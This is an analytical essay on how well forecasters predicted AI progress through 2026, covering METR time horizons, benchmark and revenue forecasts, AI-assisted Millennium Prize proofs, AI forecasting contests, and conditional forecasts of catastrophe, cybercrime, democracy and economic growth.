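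Growth in computing also has limits. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that training runs could probably keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, with electricity and chip supply as the tightest constraints. Another ten years at that rate would require a further million-fold increase in computing, and more efficient chips could supply only some of it. Data may run short before computing does. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues expected in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the largest training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032.

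Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of text wherever a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. METR's main tasks are of this kind. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on work whose answers are harder to check. In the November report, METR also tried tasks that need judgment. Faisal describes one in which models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff graded the designs. The staff would not have used any of them, but they rated Claude Opus 5.5's as borderline. A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the standard.

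Figures from inside AI companies show how much the type of work matters. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI can do real research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and he says the gap is growing. A constant gap would matter little for 2040, since even a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, but a difference in growth rate would matter a great deal.

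OpenAI's own success rates allow a rough check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives them for March and October 2026. The last two rows of the table show the results of fitting METR's logistic formula to each pair of figures, using the middle of each range as the task length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
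| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon on real work doubled in about five months, which isn't far from METR's trend, but at 80% it barely moved. Agents improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures come from extending the curve well below the shortest tasks in the data, so they could easily be off by a factor of two, but the October figure is close to Naam's. Each side of this dispute may be right about the success rate it uses. METR expects its 50% and 80% trends to stay similar, as they have on its own tasks.

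Governments or companies could also slow growth on purpose, and curves fitted to past horizons don't account for that possibility. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary global slowdown, and several rival companies supported it.

### What the panel forecast in spring 2026

In the same spring 2026 wave as the questions on AGI, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year, giving 1.5 hours as the starting value. It also asked when a model would first reach eight hours.

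| Group | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | 50% chance of 8 hours by |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes. The panel had expected growth of that size to take more than eight months, but most of it came within three weeks of the survey's opening.

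The median expert predicted that the time horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. That matched METR's average since 2019, which was already out of date. At METR's published rate for models since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the horizon would have reached nearly six hours.

It is hard to say exactly how low the forecasts were. Naam, writing in November, puts Mythos Preview at four hours, which would exceed all three medians. Multiplying out his comparisons with Google and OpenAI gives 80% horizons of roughly six and nine hours for current models. Those figures are extrapolations from other benchmarks, not METR measurements, and the question runs until 31 December. But the record can only rise before then, so the medians will almost certainly be too low or, at best, about right.

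The eight-hour forecasts look worse. Starting from three hours and six minutes in May, the trend of doubling every seven months reaches eight hours in early 2027, and doubling every 3.6 months would have reached it in October 2026. Only the superforecasters' forecasts were close to these dates.

The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours during 2030, its doubling time must rise from seven months to at least 29 months. Exponential growth bias would not produce a forecast that late, because even someone who added the same number of hours each year, at the rate implied by the experts' own forecast for 2026, would reach eight hours in autumn 2028. So the experts either expected a sharp slowdown almost immediately or answered the two questions without comparing them. The format may have contributed, since experts had to give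 a quantity for one question and a date for the other, and AI researchers have answered such pairs inconsistently before. Some experts may also have doubted that METR would still be able to measure an eight-hour horizon.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March she thought this was much too low because of the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6, and she guessed more than 100 hours instead. In November METR reported 27 hours, very close to her first forecast. The comparison isn't exact, because her second guess was about tasks like those in the old set. But she had more than quadrupled her estimate after one new model, whose measured horizon was uncertain by a factor of twelve.

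## How the forecasts of 2025 have turned out so far

Forecasts made in 2025 were too low more often than too high, by a wide margin for mathematics and company revenue. The record is more mixed than the best-known misses suggest, partly because it often becomes clear that a forecast was too low years before it becomes clear that another was too high.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter or X, so they were not a cross-section of experts. About three-quarters had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, twelve years earlier than the date from the last AI Impacts survey.

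| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
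| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Its accuracy on FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were well below the final result and those made afterwards were about 10% above it, so the errors largely cancelled.

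On Cybench, some respondents judged the test hard and did not extrapolate from past results. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-Bench Verified, several forecast scores close to the ceiling, reasoning that scores climb quickly in the steep part of an S-curve. Scores stopped rising before that point, for reasons Epoch AI finds slightly puzzling.

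Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 80% of the ranges for the benchmarks contained the result, which is much better than people usually manage, but only 58% of those for revenue did. This is a weak test of calibration because everyone was forecasting the same few numbers.

The median revenue forecast was only about half the true figure, even though these respondents expected faster AI progress than almost anyone. Part of the shortfall came from an outdated starting value. The survey used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting value. The old figure therefore accounts for perhaps 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which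 was nearly fivefold.

Some forecasters expected job losses and safety fears to push AI up the public's list of national problems in 2025, but it hardly rose.

The survey also covered the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median forecasts were a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% that the level for model autonomy would do the same, and 30% that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high. All three happened. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. The three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on each question. On weapons, many respondents argued that a model would struggle to invent a truly new threat, which seems to have been correct. But a model can also reach the high level by giving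 real help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 apparently did.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy was likewise unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk. Someone can expect test scores to rise sharply and still expect human-level AI to take decades if they think the tests have little to do with most jobs.

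### Todd's review of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups with events up to October 2026. He thinks superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, while AI experts were closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. He thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

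Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel as a forecaster in August 2025, and he chose which comparisons to make after the results were in. The table shows some of them beside the panel's medians, which come from Murphy and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026. Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
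| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026. Median expert: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
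| Work done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The FrontierMath miss is the most impressive of these, since the score passed the median expert's forecast for 2030 about four years early. The programming result is less reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute recorded 33% for GPT-5.2, but a reader pointed out that the hard set it used had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 53% would mean eight. With so few problems, a few lucky answers can change the score a lot.

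The forecasts of AI use at work are less of an underestimate than they look. The panel's organisers told respondents that AI assisted with 2% of US working hours in late 2024, but the economists behind that figure later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecaster who started from 2% and predicted 4% expected use to double. If the 5.7% comes from the same revised series, as seems likely, use rose by only about 40%, so the forecasters overestimated growth even though they underestimated the level. Growth matters more than the level for a forecast of 2040.

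I would not lean heavily on the ranking either.

Murphy and colleagues found that experts and superforecasters agreed on most questions, and in spring 2026 the superforecasters gave the earlier and better date for an eight-hour time horizon. The company leaders' ranking depends on how one reads their vaguer statements. Not every forecast was too low. Todd's own median forecast for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which may prove too high. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he judges that they were right.

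### Why a rise from 2% to 4% can be a large step

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small gains on hard benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, even though it looks the same as a rise from 10% to 12%.

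When a score is low, the model can't yet solve most of the problems, and each improvement lets it solve a few more. If scores follow an S-curve, they grow almost exponentially at this stage. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 32% after two years. A forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% in the first six months, and expects it to keep gaining two points every six months, would predict 10%.

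A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so a better measure is the odds, p / (1 − p), the ratio of problems solved to problems missed. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the odds grow by a constant factor over equal periods, even near the ceiling.

| Change in score | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2.0 |
| 10% to 20% | 2.3 |
| 10% to 12% | 1.2 |
| 2% to 40.7% (FrontierMath, 2025) | 34 |
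| 40.7% to 94% (FrontierMath, to September 2026) | 23 |

The odds of a correct answer on FrontierMath doubled about every 2.4 months in 2025 and about every two months in 2026. These figures are rough, because a single new model accounted for much of the 2025 rise and a few faulty problems can distort scores near 100%. Still, the 2026 rise would have surprised a forecaster who worked in odds much less than one who worked in percentage points.

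### The Millennium Prize question

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In its second wave, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast how likely AI was to solve another or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts said about 30% or less and another quarter about 81% or more.

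According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis's remark of January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems within a year and a half. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer. Experts with low forecasts replied that an Olympiad problem takes an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. As with FrontierMath, many doubted that language models could produce new concepts, and some thought a solution would need an entirely new kind of AI. One pointed out that developers train models on problems with known rewards, which may not make the models better than the best humans.

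Low forecasters also cited the record of one solution in 25 years, but this argument is weaker than it sounds. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one more is 18% in five years and 45% in fifteen, even if AI doesn't speed up progress. Most mathematicians would presumably be using AI by 2040, so 60% was not a bold forecast. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's first paper, preferred to count from when mathematicians first posed the problems, about a century ago on average, which makes solutions look much rarer. But the institute chose only problems that were still open in 2000, so none could have been solved earlier.

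Other forecasters expected a longer wait. Todd reports that AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for an AI solving one independently and publishing in a peer-reviewed journal. Todd gave only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

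On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that they can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof and that the proof-checking language Lean has confirmed it. The agents took about 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*. Hassabis's forecast was therefore off by about two months, though a rival company solved the problem first.

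On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and several independent checkers confirmed it within a day. Both solutions came from systems built on language models, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such models could not do this work at all. The AI Impacts date was about 28 years too late.

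The panel's question may still resolve as "no" for 2027. Its written rule requires credible reports by the Clay Mathematics Institute that a solution was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that the Clay institute considers a problem solved only after publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Even if a journal had published the Navier-Stokes proof in December 2026, the wait would last until at least December 2028. For the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between publication and the award.

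Mayland had read the prize rules and gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the question resolves as "no" for 2027, his Brier score for that date will be 0.0004 and the median expert's will be 0.01. Someone who foresaw the proofs but overlooked the waiting period in the rules, and so gave 90% for 2027, would score 0.81.

The panel's rule could be read more loosely, because it refers to reports of a solution and not the award of a prize. MathWorld records that on 11 September the Clay Mathematics Institute called Navier-Stokes "apparently" settled, though it still lists the problem as active. The organisers will have to decide whether that counts. The records of the institute's deliberations won't help them much, since its rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022) keep them secret for fifty years unless its governing bodies agree to release them.

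It is also unclear whether AI's part in the Riemann proof would count. When people claim substantial help from AI, a majority of five specialists must agree that the AI's part was original and important and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had already shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians. If that proof holds up, the specialists could reasonably doubt that the AI was necessary. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and that its president told the BBC its rules date from "a pre-AI era".

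The panel's forecasts therefore reflect both when AI would solve a problem and how long the institute would take to confirm it. An expert who knew about the two-year wait and said 20% for 2030 was giving a 20% chance of publication by the end of 2028. Many experts who gave low forecasts mentioned the wait, so the panel underestimated AI by less than it appears to have, although the wait does not explain the 2054 date.

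### AI systems as forecasters

Forecasters have also tried to predict when AI would match them at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that in 2025 Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel then forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of AI forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected from current trends that AI would outperform the site's ordinary users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

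In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to anyone, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that the winning AI's developer spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it.

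Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the ForecastBench result. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which makes them more accurate. The AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute adjusts statistically for the questions' difficulty but admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also thinks too many of the questions depend on looking up data, such as weather or sports records.

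The most serious objection is that an AI may simply copy the market price on questions that show one, and so do well without adding any information. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line*, an analysis of the ForecastBench scores, found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown and that none demonstrably beat it.

In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, a panel member remarks that if enough AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance. Some of the superforecasters who expected an early AI win therefore didn't think it would mean much.

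Metaculus runs a test that avoids several of these problems. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answer the same new questions, and the organisers hide the professionals' answers from the AI systems. The organisers then combine each team's forecasts into one. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's average score per question |
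|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

Wilson (2026) notes in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the last gap is far too small to be statistically significant. A small sample can hide a real difference, so this doesn't prove the teams are equal. The spring result is more informative, because Metaculus gives a 95% interval of −4.9 to 2.4, which rules out a gap close to the previous year's. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Good Judgment cites Metaculus's professionals as winning "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in 2026.

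Silver's forecast was far too late and Cowen's was about right, at least for questions that close within a few months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) says language models are now close to the best humans on social and political questions. Its author, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that they could not compete. Nobody has tested AI systems on questions several years ahead, because good systems haven't existed for long enough. An AI's forecast for 2040 therefore has no better track record behind it than a panel's.

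### Why early results exaggerate underestimation

A question that asks whether something will happen by the end of 2040 can resolve early only as "yes"; otherwise it stays open until the deadline. Before then, the resolved questions cover only events that happened, so scoring them makes even a perfect forecaster appear to have expected too little.

In a hypothetical example, a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten different AI achievements a 30% chance of happening by the end of 2040, so three of them happen, in 2026, 2031 and 2037.

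| Scored at the end of | Questions resolved | Share resolved as "yes" | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 2031 | 2 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 2037 | 3 | 100% | 0.49 |
| 2040 | 10 | 30% | 0.21 |

For fourteen years the forecaster looks badly wrong, scoring about twice as badly as a coin toss would. Then seven questions resolve as "no" on the same day, and the forecasts prove exactly right.

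Forecasts of a record score or a company's revenue have a similar problem, because they can be proved too low before their target date but not too high. When the record on FrontierMath reached 94% in 2026, it showed that the experts' forecast of 75% for 2030 was too low. A forecast of 99% could not have been proved too high until 2030. The same applies to the programming forecasts for 2030, the Millennium Prize forecasts, the 2054 date and the predictions of when AI would match superforecasters. It applies less to the superforecasters' revenue forecast for December 2026, because little of the period was left.

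The AI Digest results don't have this bias, because the organisers settled the questions at the end of 2025 whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The same is true of the figures for AI-assisted work at the end of 2025, the *AI 2027* revenue forecast for September 2026 and the benchmark misses from the 2022 tournament, all of which had fixed dates that have passed. The forecasts in this group were still far too low on revenue and too low on several benchmarks, so the bias can't explain the whole pattern. But the group also includes forecasts that were too high, on software faults and public concern, and an early look at forecasts for 2040 would miss errors of this kind.

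The bias distorts the count of how often forecasters were too low, but it doesn't make a large miss on a single question any smaller. A researcher who gave AI almost no chance of solving a Millennium problem before 2030 was wrong, however the other questions turn out.

Organisers can correct for this by asking for probabilities at several dates and counting the questions that are still open. If the forecaster in the example had also given each event a 10% chance by the end of 2026, the expected number of events by then would have been one, which is what happened. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked several of its questions for 2027 and 2030 as well as 2040, so at the end of 2027 the organisers can score all the forecasts for that date together, including those for events that didn't happen.

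## Forecasts of catastrophe and economic change under slow and rapid AI progress

A forecast of harm from AI depends on how fast the forecaster expects AI to improve and what they expect the improvement to do. To separate these two beliefs, organisers ask for conditional forecasts: respondents assume a particular pace of progress and then estimate the harm. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made such forecasts about catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarian government in May and June 2026. A survey completed a few months earlier asked for conditional forecasts of economic growth and jobs, and found that economists disagree far more about what AI will do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve.

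### Why forecasters answer the same question twice

Suppose, for simplicity, that AI progress can only be slow or rapid. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then

P(catastrophe) = P(rapid) × P(catastrophe, given rapid) + P(slow) × P(catastrophe, given slow).

Two people can reach the same total from quite different beliefs:

| | Chance of rapid progress | Catastrophe if rapid | Catastrophe if slow | Overall chance |
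|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 25% | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Second person | 75% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 4% |

If AI improved rapidly, the first person's estimate would rise from 4% to 10%, while the second's would hardly change, so news about AI progress should worry the first person much more. The last column doesn't show this difference, because the two estimates there are similar.

The panel's questions used the same slow and rapid scenarios for 2030 as its first wave. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it is at least as good as the best people at most work.

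### The chance of a catastrophe

For the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. Today that would be over 800 million people. The table gives the experts' median probability that AI directly causes such a catastrophe.

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
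|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute's headline figure was a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is two and a half times as large.

The gap in 2100 is surprising because the scenarios only specify what happens up to 2030. A world with slow progress until then has seventy years to catch up, yet the median expert gives it a fifth of the risk of the rapid scenario. The experts may think speed itself is dangerous, since both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. Another possible explanation is that slow progress up to 2030 would suggest that very capable AI is harder to build than it looks, and so further off.

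The experts disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Those who expected a restriction early pointed to Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others expected it late because they thought such voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released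 both models.

The panel also forecast catastrophes from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 15% chance of one by 2100, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Under slow progress, the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe was 2%. Dividing that by 30% suggests a total of about 7%, which leaves roughly 5% for other causes in both scenarios. This is approximate because a ratio of medians need not equal the median ratio, but it suggests that the experts expected other dangers to stay about the same under rapid AI progress. Some experts would object to separating the risks this way, because they thought AI was becoming so entangled with war, disease and other threats that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine.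 Experts who gave AI a smaller share considered those threats serious enough on their own.

These forecasts are lower than some from inside AI companies. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The panel's median expert gave half that for a far less severe disaster by 2050, even assuming rapid AI progress.

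### Smaller harms

Most of the panel expected AI to cause a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that the disaster, if it happens, comes by 2031 and a 50% chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Respondents most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Fewer mentioned transport accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

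Cybercrime losses are easier to track. Americans reported losses of $10.3 billion to the FBI in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The last column of the table extends that growth, about 27% a year, for comparison with the median expert's forecasts.

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress | 2022–2025 trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $26 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $42 billion |
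| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $86 billion |

The institute emphasised that losses in 2031 would be 52% higher under rapid progress, but even that forecast is below the recent trend by then. Experts who expected high losses argued that deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages would make fraud more common. They also argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders, who have to protect old computer systems and people who are easily deceived. If so, it is odd that the median expert expected losses to grow by only 12% a year between 2028 and 2031 in a world where AI outperforms people at most things. Perhaps the experts expected defences to catch up. They may also have been reluctant to assume that exponential growth would continue, as they seem to have been with AI's use of electricity. They did assign a quarter of the probability in the rapid scenario to losses above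 $93 billion.

The question about democracy used an index from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company. The company classes two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Without any assumption about AI, the median expert and superforecaster expected that number to be about the same in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Respondents with high forecasts argued that AI improves the tools for surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought that rapid progress widens the range of possible political outcomes, and that most of the added outcomes are less democratic.

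The experts' 5% chance that at least three of the eight countries would become authoritarian looks low beside their 25% chance for at least two. These forecasts almost exactly match what would happen if each country had an independent 12% chance, which gives a 25% chance of at least two and a 6% chance of at least three. But according to the argument about surveillance, the same cause would affect all eight countries at once, which should bring the chance of three or more closer to the chance of two or more.

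### What economists expect from rapid progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) used the same three scenarios to ask about the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and less often cited than those invited.

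The table shows each group's median forecasts of annual growth in GDP, the total output of the economy. "Overall" forecasts assume no particular scenario.

| Group | Slow, 2025–29 | Moderate, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
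| Public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Weighting their 2025–29 forecasts for each scenario by these chances gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast for those years. Their answers were therefore much more consistent than those of the AI researchers who gave dates for tasks and jobs more than fifty years apart, partly because Karger and colleagues sent contradictory answers back and invited people to revise them.

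The economists' forecast for rapid progress is growth of 3.5% a year, which is modest for a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. That rate is a little below the US average of about 4% between 1951 and 1973, but it would still make the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than in the overall forecast. Every group's median was far below the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI consider possible.

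Economists most often attributed this to slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity noticeably. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that under rapid progress, unrest or many people leaving work could hold growth back. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

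Forecasts about work changed more. The labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | Overall, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| AI experts | 61% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| Superforecasters | 62% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Public | 62% | 61% | 60% | 58% |

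Much of the expected fall is due to population ageing rather than AI. Even under slow progress, the economists expected 61.5% in 2030 and 59.2% in 2050. The 2050 figure is 4.2 percentage points higher than their forecast under rapid progress. That difference equals about 11 million of today's 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million lost jobs.

The median forecasts leave out a lot of uncertainty. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full ranges for labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% ran from about 45% to 65%. A rate of 65% would mean a larger share of adults in the labour force than today, while 45% would mean that tens of millions had left it.

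### Dividing disagreement between pace and effects

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compared published forecasts and concluded that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will improve, not about the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this on their own respondents by splitting the variance of the forecasts into four parts. They illustrate the method with two imaginary forecasters of GDP growth:

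| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if slow or moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% ± 0.9 | 2.0% ± 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0% ± 0.9 | 2.4% ± 0.6 |

The ± figures are standard deviations. The average chance of rapid progress is 25%. A gives that scenario four times as much probability as B, so A's view of it gets four times the weight, and the combined forecast for growth under rapid progress is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. The same method gives 2.24% for slow or moderate progress. The two scenarios are therefore 5.36 points apart, and the four parts follow:

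1. Each forecaster is unsure what growth would be even within one scenario. This adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47.
2. A and B disagree about growth within each scenario, for example 8% against 6% if progress is rapid. Weighted in the same way, this adds 0.19.
3. Each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen. For A this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.36² = 6.9, for B it is 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.36² = 2.6, and the average is 4.74.
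4. A and B disagree about the chance of rapid progress. Their answers of 40% and 10% each lie 15 points from the average, which adds 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.

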